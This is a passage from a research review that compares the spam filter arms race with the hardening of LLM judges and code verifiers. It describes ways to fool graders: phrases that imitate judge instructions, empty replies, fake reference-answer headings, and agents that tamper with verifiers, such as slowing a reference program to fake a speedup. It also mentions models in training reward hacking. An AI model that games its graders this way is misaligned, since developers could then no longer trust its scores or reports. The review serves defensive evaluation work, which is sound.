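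*The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that SpamAssassin's overall effectiveness had not changed much over two years as both the filter and spam evolved. This fits a plateau or a treadmill better than convergence, but two years is a short time and the project is weak evidence by itself.

### How many tricks die out

In 2006, Pu and Webb studied how the use of individual spam techniques changes over time by following 495 of SpamAssassin's tests month by month through an archive of spam. They classed a technique as extinct if its use had fallen to zero or nearly zero, co-existent if a steady share of spam still used it at the end, and complex if its use fluctuated widely or combined several patterns. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), repeated the study with 169,274 spam messages from two South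 African collections, one from a personal mail server and one from a service for schools.

Pu and Webb found that 48% of techniques died out, 13% persisted and 39% fluctuated. Irwin and Friedman's figures were 51%, 31% and 18%. Both studies found that about half died out, but they disagree about how many of the rest persisted. Irwin and Friedman think the main reason is that Pu and Webb didn't publish their procedure for sorting techniques into classes, so they had to use their own definitions. They also used a newer version of SpamAssassin, which kept only 383 of the 795 tests in the older one, and they had about 3,400 messages a month from few sources, while Pu and Webb had nearly 39,000 a month from many.

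Even the agreement about extinction could be partly a coincidence. Irwin and Friedman's formula classed a technique as extinct if it was missing from the final month, unless its use had fluctuated enough to count as complex. Techniques that had hardly ever appeared were also classed as extinct. In a small collection, many rare techniques will be missing in any month, so the 51% may include some that spammers had never widely used and others they had not given up.

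Irwin and Friedman suggest that all spam techniques eventually die out, some more slowly than others. Guerra and colleagues' results show how much the pace can vary. After SpamAssassin 2.6.4 began to detect a faulty message identifier that imitated Microsoft Outlook, the share of spam containing it fell from 23% to 1%. Subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13% to 1% of spam after the 2002 release. But illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% of spam after SpamAssassin began to detect them, and became less common only after 2008.

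A spam technique can persist without working. Each SpamAssassin rule contributes only part of a message's score, so a message that uses a persistent trick can still end up in the spam folder because it also matches other rules. Several of the signs that became more common after detection concern the name that the sending computer gives for itself. They may have become more common because more spam was sent through infected home computers, and the spammers who rented those computers may not have cared what names the machines gave.

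### Weaknesses of this evidence

The Spam Archive contains no legitimate mail, so Guerra and colleagues couldn't measure how often the filters blocked legitimate messages (false positives). A rule that matched every email would have looked excellent in their study. Developers may have removed some rules because those rules blocked legitimate messages, but we can't tell from the archive. Counting matches also favours releases with more rules, and 3.2.0 had 636, while the releases on either side of it had 500 and 475. This probably matters less, since Guerra and colleagues got similar results when they compared total scores.

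The archive's contents also changed for reasons unrelated to filters. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014), which studied the same collection up to 2013, reports Guenter's explanation for a spike in 2006. One trap accepted mail for any address at its domain and received more and more spam, most of it duplicating what other traps had caught. That trap was out of use after 2006. If its spam matched the rules in release 3.2.0 especially well, losing it could partly explain the drop from over 65% to under 30%.

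Changes in what spammers sell can also look like a reaction to filters. Fawcett describes a flood of spam in April 2003 for playing cards that showed "Iraq's Most Wanted". It soon ended, and its words were no longer useful signs of spam. Messages about money trapped in a Nigerian bank account declined after police arrested the people behind the original scam. Wang, Irani and Pu found that business news was the most common topic in the archive until 2004. The most common topic changed often after that, and at different times it was software, medicines or account information. A rule that looks for a product's name will match fewer messages once spammers advertise the product less, whether or not any spammer has noticed the rule.

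When a trick declines after a filter adds a rule against it, the decline may not be a reaction to the rule. Developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and many of those tricks are at a temporary peak, so their use would fall after the release even if spammers ignored filters. In one well-known case, spam that used formatting code to break up words became less common from the end of 2003. Guerra and colleagues attribute the decline to filters because SpamAssassin gained rules against the trick in release 3.0.0, but that release came out in June 2004, about six months after the decline began. Other filters may have detected the trick earlier, or spammers may have dropped it for another reason.

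Hotmail provides better evidence that spammers reacted to filters. Its engineers found that some new filtering techniques worked well on a broad range of stored mail, but that spammers had adapted within a week of Hotmail introducing them. Changing fashions in spam would not easily explain such a fast change.

Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, trained filters on spam from single years and tested each on every other year from 2000 to 2016. The filter trained on spam from 2000 became much less accurate after 2001. Filters trained on 2005, 2010 or 2015 stayed accurate in every year, and one trained on all the years did best. All the legitimate mail came from a single old collection, the emails of the energy company Enron, and the names "dave" and "daren" were among the strongest signs of legitimate mail. The later filters may therefore have stayed accurate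 because they learned to recognise Enron's correspondence, which would be easy to tell from spam of any year, rather than because spam stopped changing in ways that matter.

### What kept inboxes usable

Filters that read only the content of messages worked well by 2004, provided that someone kept correcting them. In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation* (2006), Cormack and Lynam tested eleven variants of six filters on 49,086 messages that one person received over eight months. They gave each filter the messages in their original order and told it the right answer after each one. They concluded that content-based filters could remove 98% of spam while losing 0.1% of legitimate mail.

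Irwin and Friedman cite an upper estimate of 800 spam messages in every 1,000. At that rate, such a filter lets 16 spam messages into an inbox with 200 legitimate ones. About 7% of the inbox is then spam, which is annoying but manageable. However, these results depend on immediate and perfect corrections, which ordinary users don't provide.

Mail providers came close by collecting reports from very large numbers of people. According to Apache's conference notes, by 2004 Hotmail volunteers were labelling tens of thousands of messages a day, chosen at random from their own mail. Hotmail used the labels to retrain its filter. In a series of public tests that Cormack coordinated, filters did about as well on new email as on old, so there was no clear sign that spam was getting harder to detect. But filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks older.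 Retraining seems to have kept performance steady without reducing the need for more retraining.

Old spam was still worth keeping in the training set. Bhuthegowda simulated a spammer who knew the weight the filter gave to each word and altered each new batch of spam to evade it. When the spammer did this by removing suspicious words, a filter retrained on all the altered spam so far did best in every test. This agrees with the argument from Balcan and colleagues' game for keeping earlier attacks.

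Providers also began to rely on information that a spammer can't change by rewording the message. *The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) describes several of these methods. A mail server can refuse messages from internet addresses on a shared blacklist. With greylisting, the server refuses the first message from a suspicious sending server without checking its content, records the attempt, and accepts the message if the sender tries again. This worked because ordinary mail servers retry automatically, while spammers rarely did.

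A third method, DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), has the sender's domain attach a digital signature that the receiving server can check. The signature makes it harder for a spammer to pose as a bank, and it lets a provider build a reputation for each domain. But a valid signature doesn't mean that the message is trustworthy, because spammers can register domains and sign their own mail.

Spammers found ways around these defences as well. Ramachandran and Feamster's *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* examined more than 10 million spam messages collected over 18 months, and studied tactics such as sending through networks of infected computers and hijacking internet traffic routes. These tactics take more effort than changing a few words, and they leave traces. Apache's notes describe how Richard Clayton, working with the British internet provider Demon, looked for customers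 whose outgoing mail produced an unusual number of delivery failures. Infected computers cause these failures because spammers' lists include many addresses that no longer exist. When Demon first switched on this detection system, it found about 40 infected customers a day.

Combining methods helped too, because a spammer then has to evade all of them with the same message. Apache's notes also cover tests of an IBM filter, in which one content method alone caught 86% of spam and the full combination caught 96%. Both blocked fewer than 0.01% of legitimate messages.

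Companies have since quoted much higher figures. Ferrara reports that Cisco, which sells email security equipment, advertised in 2019 that its product detected over 99.9% of incoming spam and wrongly blocked fewer than one legitimate message in a million. In the example above, fewer than one of the 800 spam messages would reach the inbox. This is Cisco's own claim, and outsiders would struggle to check how such systems work. Ferrara suspects that much of the best research is secret, partly for commercial reasons and partly because publishing it would help spammers. If Cisco's figure is even roughly right, the plateau for filtering as a whole is very low, although the contest over content never ended.

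### How judging differs from spam filtering

LLM judges are in a weaker position than spam filters in several ways. One is that attackers can learn more from them. Spammers can open accounts with a large mail provider, send themselves test messages and see which ones reach the inbox, but they don't see the filter's score, and the filter may change before they send the rest. A model in training gets a grade for every answer it produces, and the training procedure uses all of those grades. Contestants usually learn less. A leaderboard may publish one score per entry, for example, although an author who expects an AI reviewer can practise on a publicly available model. Hiding the grader can therefore help against contestants, as in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, where Claude Opus 5 succeeded far less often without the verifier's source code, but it doesn't stop a model in training from learning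 through its grades.

Spam also has to persuade the person who opens it. It must usually name a product, tell a story or include a link, which limits how far a spammer can disguise it. Hayes points out that most of the huge number of possible spellings of "Viagra" would be unreadable to people as well as to filters. An answer written for an LLM judge often has no other reader, so it can drop everything except the part that fools the judge. In Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, the model announced solutions without giving them. A manuscript is more like spam because people will probably read it too, and hidden instructions are attractive because they influence the AI reviewer without putting off the human readers. For other tasks, a developer can restore some of this constraint by requiring something hard to fake, such as a program that has to run correctly on inputs the model hasn't seen.

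Sender reputation has no real equivalent in training, because every answer comes from the same model and the developer can't block that model without stopping the run. Reputation could work better on public leaderboards, where companies enter under their own names and would be embarrassed if organisers caught them cheating. Conferences often hide authors' names from reviewers, but organisers know the authors' identities and could exclude repeat offenders. For agents, the nearest equivalent to sender information may be a log of the commands they ran. If an agent edited the timing function before reporting a fast program, the log would show the edit even if the answer didn't.

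A judge used to train a model may have it easier than a spam filter in one respect, because wrongly rejecting honest work does less harm. Fawcett explains that losing a legitimate email is usually far worse than seeing an unwanted one, and cites researchers whose filter blocked a message only if it was at least 99.9% likely to be spam. An executive at the filtering company BrightMail argued that losing even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of filtering, because people then have to search their spam folders. Spam filters therefore let doubtful messages through, whereas a training judge can reject doubtful answers because the model will produce many more.

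That holds only if the judge's mistakes are scattered. If the judge regularly rejects one kind of correct answer, such as an unusual but valid proof, training will teach the model to avoid such answers. When the judge is reviewing a paper or deciding who wins a contest, a wrong rejection can also harm an honest author or entrant more than a lost email would.

Spam filtering and model training also run at different speeds. SpamAssassin's developers published 25 versions between 2002 and 2010, or about three a year, while spammers targeting Hotmail could adapt in a week. In a training run, the model changes after every batch of answers, while the judge typically stays the same until the run ends. But the developer, unlike a mail provider, controls both sides and can pause the run to read the answers and retrain the judge.

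Spammers also adapted at different speeds, so rules from 2002 still caught some messages in 2010. Some contestants may likewise keep copying published tricks long after others have moved on, so blocking known attacks would still stop some of them. A training run has no slow adapters of this kind, because once a trick stops earning a reward, the model shifts towards whatever still does. The old defence is then useful mainly for preventing a return to the old trick.

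## Experiments that harden a judge once and then attack it again

Unhardened LLM judges are easy to fool. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for short phrases that would raise a judge's score when added to any text. They found the phrases by attacking one model, then tested them on other judges. The phrases could make a judge give the maximum score whatever the text. Judges that compared two answers were much harder to fool than judges that scored one.

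Li, Xu and colleagues found the same difference with 15 attacks, eight written by hand and seven produced by automated search. Each attack altered a deliberately poor answer. The most effective one combined several hand-written tricks, which imitate instructions to the judge or a finished evaluation. On translations, it succeeded 94.6% of the time when the judge scored a single answer. When the judge also saw a good answer and had to pick the better one, the attack succeeded 51.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

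The 94.6% is less alarming than it looks, because an attack can count as a success even when it lowers the judge's score. An attack can change an answer's quality as well as its score, so Li, Xu and colleagues subtract the change in quality, as measured by a separate automatic metric, from the change in the judge's score, and count any result above zero as a success. If the attack text lowers a translation's measured quality by 0.2 and the judge lowers its score by only 0.1, the attack has succeeded. The 51.1% doesn't have this problem, because there an attack succeeds only if the judge chooses the worse answer.

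Some judges accept replies that contain no answer. Zhao and colleagues tested ten such replies, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and stock opening phrases in four languages. Averaged over five sets of questions, Llama-3-70B accepted them as correct 81% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and o1 6%. The rates differed widely between datasets. Claude accepted the blank space on 58% of questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, but never on a set covering many subjects.

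Al Masoud and colleagues attribute this to judges solving the question themselves instead of grading the given answer, and add that larger models do it more. One of Zhao and colleagues' experiments fits that explanation. When they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the reply and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on MATH. It fell only from 62% to 50% on broader reasoning problems, where a judge often needs to see the question. Among the Qwen2.5 models they tested, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined low false positive rates with good accuracy, and the rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues treat their own explanation of this size effect as preliminary.

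### Filters, warnings and better prompts

The simplest way to harden a judge is to change what surrounds the model without changing the model itself. Li, Xu and colleagues tested eight such defences on translations, where attacks succeeded about 60% of the time without any defence. The table gives the results for seven of them. For the filters and the detector, the last column shows the share of honest answers they let through. For the other defences, it shows how well they preserved the judge's normal scores.

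| Defence | Attack success rate | Honest grading preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the answer into unusual tokens | 17% | 30% |
| Perplexity filter, applied section by section | 22% | 40% |
| An LLM that looks for attacks | 27% | 67% |
| Perplexity filter, applied to the whole answer | 28% | 43% |
| Markers around the answer | 61% | 93% |
| A warning in the judge's instructions | 62% | 93% |
| Reminders before and after the answer | 64% | 92% |

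The defences that stopped most attacks also ruined much of the honest grading, and those that preserved it stopped almost no attacks. The eighth defence, which uses a structured format to separate instructions from answers, reduced attack success by about 6 percentage points and preserved 84% of honest grading. The LLM detector offered the best compromise, but it still rejected a third of honest answers. The hand-written attacks used fixed templates, so these figures don't show how well the defences would work against an attacker who adapted to them.

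Rewriting the judge's instructions gave mixed results. In an earlier version of their paper, Li, Xu and colleagues took a widely used prompt and changed one component at a time to make OpenChat, a small open model, resist one attack on translations from Chinese to English. They then tested the new prompt on other language pairs, two more attacks and three more judges. The new prompt cut the attacks' average success rate from 62% to 18% on Mistral-7B and from 15% to 4% on Qwen2.5-7B, but raised it from 2% to 6% on OpenChat itself.

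They also attacked PAI-Judge, a commercial judge on Alibaba's cloud platform. The standard attacks hardly changed its scores, which suggests that Alibaba had already defended it against them. But combining two techniques that each had little effect alone raised the overall score of an irrelevant answer from 2 to 8.

### Retraining a judge on one kind of trick

Zhao and colleagues hardened their judge by retraining it on an existing set of 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 new bad ones. They had GPT-4o-mini write full solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. A first sentence usually describes what the solution will do without doing any of it. Zhao and colleagues checked that the training data contained none of the ten replies they planned to test, so the test used held-out attacks.

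They called the result Master-RM. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted the ten replies 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst. It was also about as accurate on ordinary answers as before. Its agreement with human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a judge trained only on the original 160,000 answers.

That comparison judge also shows that most of the robustness came from ordinary training in grading rather than from the hardening. Before any training as a judge, the underlying model (Qwen2.5-7B) accepted the ten replies 12.6% of the time. Training on the original 160,000 answers reduced this to 1.1%, and the 20,000 truncated solutions reduced it further to 0.1%.

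The extra examples of truncated solutions almost eliminated the weakness they were meant to remove, but they left Master-RM nearly as vulnerable to other attacks as the comparison judge. Li, Wu and Liu later tested both judges with the much larger set of attack strings (short pieces of text) they had collected for *AdvJudge-Zero*. At least one string fooled the comparison judge on 10.8% of MATH questions and Master-RM on 9.6%. On three other datasets, the two judges were within 0.4 percentage points of each other.

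### Known and held-out attacks in *AdvJudge-Zero*

*AdvJudge-Zero* is the most detailed test so far of how well hardening protects a judge against attacks that weren't used to harden it. Its search program uses a language model to generate strings that the model would be likely to write where an answer belongs, then checks which ones change a judge's verdict from no to yes. Li, Wu and Liu ran it on six general-purpose judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, using four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and question set, the strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of questions.

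In these percentages, a question counts as lost if any string in the set works. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the best single string worked on 33% of questions, the best 70 together on 71%, and all 936 on 99.85%.

Results also depend heavily on which attacks a tester happens to have. In Li, Wu and Liu's tests, Zhao and colleagues' ten replies almost never fooled Omni-Judge, a mathematics judge built on Llama 3. The new strings fooled it on at least 96% of questions in all three mathematics datasets. (Zhao and colleagues had measured an average false positive rate of 14% for the same judge and the same replies, perhaps because they formatted the prompt differently.)

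Li, Wu and Liu then hardened three judges, training each on 10,000 examples. Half were right answers, and the rest were split about equally among attack strings alone, attack strings inside a plausible sentence, and ordinary wrong answers. To obtain held-out attacks, they divided the strings by the family of the model that produced them. They trained Omni-Judge on 265 strings found with Llama models and tested it on 572 found with Qwen and Gemma models. They trained the two Qwen-based judges on strings from Qwen models and tested them on strings from Llama and Gemma models.

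Ordinary hardening made every string equally likely to appear in a training example, while balanced hardening made every *kind* of string equally likely to appear. The table shows the share of questions on which at least one string worked, averaged over four datasets.

| Judge | Hardening | Known attacks | Held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | None | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| Omni-Judge | Ordinary | 0.0% | 32.3% |
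| Omni-Judge | Balanced | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | Ordinary | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | Balanced | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | None | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | Ordinary | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | Balanced | 2.9% | 0.6% |

Ordinary hardening made Omni-Judge immune to every attack it had trained on but, on average, no better against attacks held out of training. The judge overfit, learning to recognise particular strings without learning what was wrong with them. The success rate of the held-out attacks fell from 62% to 40% on school arithmetic but rose from 34% to 72% on the dataset that covers many subjects.

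On that dataset, 99% of the successful attacks imitated the heading that introduces the reference answer in the judge's prompt. Only 2 of Omni-Judge's 265 training strings did this, while 230 belonged to the two most common kinds. This explains why ordinary hardening didn't help, but not why it made things worse. The training data also included 5,000 right answers, most of them just the reference answer after a few introductory words. These may have made the judge more likely to accept anything that looked like a reference answer.

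Balanced sampling trains the judge on more examples of the rare kinds of attack string. Li, Wu and Liu sorted the strings into nine kinds using simple rules based on features such as the markers that separate turns in a chat. About 1,670 of the training examples were attack strings on their own. About 13 of these would imitate the reference-answer heading under ordinary sampling, compared with about 185 under balanced sampling. With balanced sampling, the held-out rate fell to 17% on the many-subject dataset and to 10% on average over all four datasets.

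Balancing works only with the right categories. Li, Wu and Liu also tried grouping the same 265 strings automatically, first by which questions each string worked on and then by how similar the strings looked as text. Balancing across those groups gave held-out rates of 97% and almost 100%, far worse than no hardening. The rules that worked came from reading about 100 of the strings for what they had in common. Two LLMs, given only short definitions of the nine kinds, sorted the strings almost identically, so the categories are clear once somebody has thought of them, but a defender can't write a category for a kind of attack that nobody has seen yet.

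### Why 50 strings did worse than 10

Li, Wu and Liu also varied how many different strings Omni-Judge trained on. They kept the total at 10,000 training examples, so each string appeared more often when there were fewer of them.

| Strings used in training | Held-out attacks | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 5, each of a different kind | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| 10, covering all nine kinds | 4.0% | 100% |
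| 20, spread across the kinds | 12.5% | 100% |
| 50, spread across the kinds | 99.9% | 100% |
| The 10 that fooled judges on the most questions | 98.2% | 100% |
| Zhao and colleagues' 10 replies | 15.0% | 100% |
| All 265, each kind equally often | 10.0% | 100% |
| All 265, each string equally often | 32.3% | 100% |

With five strings, the judge seems to have become too strict, since it rejected a sixth of the right answers. Ten strings worked best. Li, Wu and Liu attribute the failure at 50 to a lack of variety in the available strings. Five of the nine kinds had only two strings each, so a larger selection had to draw on the common kinds. Two of those supplied 41 of the 50 strings, which left the judge with little training on the other seven kinds.

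This can't be the whole explanation. When the judge trained on all 265 strings equally often, an even larger share of them (87%, against 82%) came from the two most common kinds, yet the held-out rate was 32% rather than 99.9%. Chance may have played a part, because each row of the table comes from a single training run. The counting method also exaggerates differences, because a question counts as lost if any one of 572 strings works. A single string that the judge always accepted would push the rate to nearly 100%.

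The exact numbers, including the 4% for ten strings, therefore deserve little weight. The comparison still shows that hardening can fail badly without tests on known attacks revealing it. The judge trained on 50 strings let known attacks through on only 0.7% of questions. A defender who replayed the full set of 265 would have thought it one of the best judges in the experiment.

The two Qwen-based judges didn't need balancing, partly because of their training strings. No single type of trick made up as much as 30% of those strings, whereas strings that imitate chat markers made up 44% of Omni-Judge's. The strings that fooled Omni-Judge on the many-subject dataset had also come from Qwen models, so the Qwen-based judges were trained on those strings rather than tested on them. When Li, Wu and Liu repeated the experiment with 5, 10, 20 and 50 strings on Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR, the held-out rate stayed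 between 0.5% and 1%. However, that judge, which was trained on the 160,000 graded answers without Zhao and colleagues' additions, had been hard to fool from the start.

Qwen3-30B improved more, from 98.3% to 0.4%, and the nature of its weakness may have helped. Li, Wu and Liu removed every held-out string that contained a chat marker, a heading or a word such as "answer" or "yes". Without those strings, the rate for the unhardened Omni-Judge fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. The rate for the unhardened Qwen3-30B fell only to 94.5%, because ordinary text fooled that judge too. A single common opening word fooled it on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset. A judge that accepts almost any reply without an answer in it can improve a great deal by learning to reject such replies, and nearly any set of attack strings would train it to do so. Omni-Judge had several narrower weaknesses and needed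 examples of each.

All the hardened judges in the first table accepted at least 99.9% of right answers, but those answers had the same form as the ones in training, a reference answer after a few introductory words. The results therefore don't show how the judges would treat a full page of correct but unusual working. Li, Wu and Liu did check that Omni-Judge hadn't just learned to reject attack strings and accept everything else. After hardening, it accepted only 9 of 11,400 ordinary wrong answers on MATH.

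### Fresh attacks on the hardened judges

For an adaptive test, Li, Wu and Liu reran their search on each hardened judge, using text that the judge itself was likely to write. None of 50 attempts fooled Omni-Judge, and none of 807 fooled Qwen3-30B, but 18 of 685 fooled Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR.

Li, Wu and Liu count only 3 of the 18 as failures of their defence. The other 15 inserted an imitation reference answer, which they regard as a separate type of attack that calls for filtering the input. This exclusion is hard to accept, because the judge still gave the wrong verdict and one of the nine kinds in their own training scheme imitates the same heading. Of the 3 they count, one was a correct answer with different spacing. In the other two, the judge missed a wrong coefficient and a difference between upper and lower case.

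The result for Omni-Judge is weak evidence of robustness, partly because it rests on only 50 attempts. If 5% of attempts succeeded in the long run, 50 attempts would still all fail about 8% of the time. More fundamentally, the same search hardly worked on Omni-Judge even before hardening. It produced 526 strings that the judge accepted, but 491 of them contained the correct answer to one of the test questions, and each of the other 35 worked on only one question. Omni-Judge tends to write plausible answers where an answer belongs, so searching its own output turns up few tricks, whereas strings from other models had fooled it almost every time. An attacker who wanted to beat the hardened Omni-Judge would generate strings with those other models and keep whatever still worked, which Li, Wu and Liu didn't try.

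The 807 failed attempts to fool the hardened Qwen3-30B are better evidence, because strings from the same search had easily fooled the unhardened version. But they all come from one method of attack, and a judge that resists one method may be vulnerable to another. Strings found with other models fooled General-Verifier, another judge in the study, on at most 4% of questions in any dataset and on none from MATH. When Li, Wu and Liu wrote ten attacks for its particular prompt format, at least one worked on 32% of MATH questions.

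Li, Wu and Liu also tested the hardened judges on a second set of strings. They repeated the original search on two general-purpose models with a different random selection of questions, and kept only the 3,954 strings that hadn't turned up the first time. At least one of these worked on 12.3% of questions for the balanced Omni-Judge and 31% for the ordinary one, close to the earlier figures of 10% and 32.3%. This check is valuable because they had compared about ten ways of hardening Omni-Judge on the same 572 held-out strings, and the best of ten can look good partly by luck.

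The second set of strings succeeded much more often than the first against the Qwen-based judges. The attack success rate rose from 0.4% to 10.3% for Qwen3-30B and from 0.5% to 8.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR. The new set had about nine times as many strings as these judges' first held-out set, which may explain part of the rise, because a question counts as a failure if any string works. Even so, the near-zero rates in the earlier table were too optimistic. The new strings were still held-out attacks rather than adaptive ones, because they came from a search on unhardened models.

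In all these tests the attack string replaced the whole answer. This is realistic for a model in training, which can drift into writing only the string, but a contestant would more often add it to a wrong answer that looks serious. Li, Wu and Liu tried this on unhardened judges, using wrong answers that the judges almost never accepted without a string. At least one string worked on 58% of questions for Omni-Judge, 28% for Llama-3.2-3B and 23% for Qwen3-30B, but on 8% or fewer for the other Qwen and Gemma judges. Adding a string to an answer is therefore much less of a danger to Qwen3-30B than replacing the answer, which had worked nearly every time. Nobody knows how much further hardening would reduce the danger, because the hardened judges weren't tested with added strings.

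The experiment gives fairly good estimates of s(0, 1), the success of old attacks on the new judge, and a weak lower bound on s(1, 1), the success of new attacks on that judge. Li, Wu and Liu didn't harden the judges a second time, so the experiment can't show whether another round would shrink the remaining 10% or so. Researchers reported in 2025 that adaptive attacks had defeated many published defences of language models, which is a reason for caution.

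### When another judge decides whether an attack worked

Researchers who study jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) usually have an LLM judge decide whether each attempt succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests how well judges do this. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, either directly or with one of four attack methods. People rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or higher as harmful.

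They compared four published safety judges with these ratings, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges were right 53% or 57% of the time on average (the paper gives both figures). One judge, the HarmBench classifier, was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct requests and 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model's.

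Making the judges stricter or more lenient didn't help. The researchers estimated how often one judge, JailJudge, would score a random harmful reply above a random harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B's replies, the figure ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the attack, again with 50% as chance. It was lowest for the one attack that uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search. Using several judges together didn't help either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On some requests, nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

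These results look worse than the four judges' everyday performance because people rated only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already marked as harmful. This spared the raters thousands of obvious refusals but excluded easy cases that the judges could have gotten right. Some disagreements may also come from differing definitions, since the human raters counted a reply as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work.

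The selection did produce another useful figure, the share of StrongREJECT's positive verdicts that people confirmed, but the paper reports it inconsistently. It counts 1,437 replies as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the percentages as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what those counts imply. The counts are probably correct, because the paper also states that higher ratings were rarer. If so, nearly four out of five apparent successes were false.

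False positives matter most when an attacker makes many attempts. The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge marks any reply as harmful. Even a judge that wrongly flagged only one harmless reply in a thousand would flag about ten in 10,000. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the strongest attack but became the weakest after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its positive verdicts that people had confirmed. They recommend collecting several positive verdicts for each request before concluding that an attack has worked.

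These errors hardly affect the results for Master-RM and *AdvJudge-Zero*. A blank space or a chat marker isn't a correct answer to a mathematics problem, so no second judge has to decide whether the verdict was wrong. The only real risk is that an attack string happens to contain the right answer, and Li, Wu and Liu removed most of those strings. Li, Xu and colleagues' figures for judges that score one answer are less reliable, because they depend on automatic measures of quality. For code, the team compared its measure with human assessments of whether an attack had made the answer better, worse or neither. The two agreed in 83% of cases where the attack had damaged the code and 77% of cases where it had left the main code intact.

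The evidence from jailbreaks is the most vulnerable to scoring errors. Where an LLM judge scored a defence as having failed, some of those failures may not be real. A judge can also miss harmful replies written in an unfamiliar style, and so undercount failures.

Unstable scoring would be a particular problem when comparing a judge before and after hardening. Correcting for a second judge's errors is simple if its error rates stay the same, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that accuracy changes with the attack and with the model under attack. Hardening also changes which attacks get through. Suppose, as an invented example, that the true success rate is 20% both before and after hardening, and that the second judge recognises 90% of real successes each time. If it wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes before hardening, the measured rate is 22%. If the new attacks produce stranger text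 and it wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 42%. The defender would conclude that hardening had nearly doubled the success rate, when only the second judge's error rate had changed. Ruling this out requires checking a sample of the verdicts by hand after every round, or using tasks whose right answers are already known.

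## Experiments that repeat attack and repair over many rounds

Li, Wu and Liu stopped after one round of hardening. Two papers from 2026 repeat attack and repair at least ten times on the same graders, with LLM agents on both sides. The graders are verifiers for tasks in which an agent works at a command line or writes code for graphics chips. These verifiers check files and running programs rather than prose, so the results may not apply to LLM judges, but they show how resistance to attacks changes from round to round.

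### How a hacker-fixer loop works

Zhong and colleagues introduced the method, which they call a hacker-fixer loop, in June 2026. In each round, a hacker agent gets up to three attempts to pass the verifier without doing the task. If an attempt succeeds, a fixer agent studies it and edits the verifier to block it. The system keeps the edit only if an honest solver still passes. In the next round, the hacker attacks the edited verifier. The loop ends when all three of the hacker's attempts in a round fail, or after ten rounds.

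The hacker can read the verifier's code, which an agent under test normally can't. This partly makes up for using a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash. On one KernelBench task, the score was the reference program's running time divided by the submitted program's. A hacker that had read the code slowed the reference program down with pointless calculations, and the verifier reported a speedup of 93,862 times. No hacker found this trick in 49 attempts without access to the code.

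Zeng and colleagues, a team that includes everyone who wrote the June paper, published a more elaborate version in October. It isolates the verifier before the first round. If the tests run in the workspace where the agent has been working, the agent can replace the Python interpreter with a program that reports success. The October system runs the tests in a fresh workspace and copies in only the files on a list. The list starts broad, and the fixer can shorten it.

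The October system is also stricter about patches. An LLM reviewer rejects any patch that removes or weakens a real test. The system then replays honest solutions from earlier runs, all of which must still pass. A solver that can't see the verifier also attempts the task from scratch. On one task, all 11 stored solutions passed with the patch in place, but the new solver's program needed a file that the patch had dropped from the list. The system rejected the patch, and the fixer restored the file while keeping the new defence.

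### Stored attacks that failed while new ones worked

In June, Zhong and colleagues measured progress on KernelBench with a stored set of attacks. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 133 attacks based on published exploits and 49 without hints. The team then scored the same submissions with successive versions of the verifier.

| Version of the verifier | Attacks based on published exploits | Attacks without hints | Honest solutions accepted |
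|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| After round 2 | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| After round 5 | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| After round 8 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| After round 13 | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The honest solutions pass only because of a repair made after the loop had finished. The reference solution had been a poor stand-in for a live solver, and the final verifier rejected every honest attempt. The team therefore had the fixer relax two defences and applied the same change to the earlier versions. This seems to explain the rebound after round 5. Before the change, the round 5 version let through only 5% of the attacks based on published exploits and none of the others, but it also rejected every honest solution, so it had been stopping many attacks by rejecting nearly everything. After the change, the versions from round 8 onwards still stopped every stored attack.

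Zhong and colleagues argue that reusing stored attacks is fair because the attacker never saw the verifier or learned whether an attempt had worked, so it would have submitted the same attacks again. That is reasonable for such an attacker, but a model in training gets feedback through its reward. The stored attacks had stopped working by round 8, while the hacker inside the loop, which could read the code, was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds. Some of those rounds only copied patches from other tasks.

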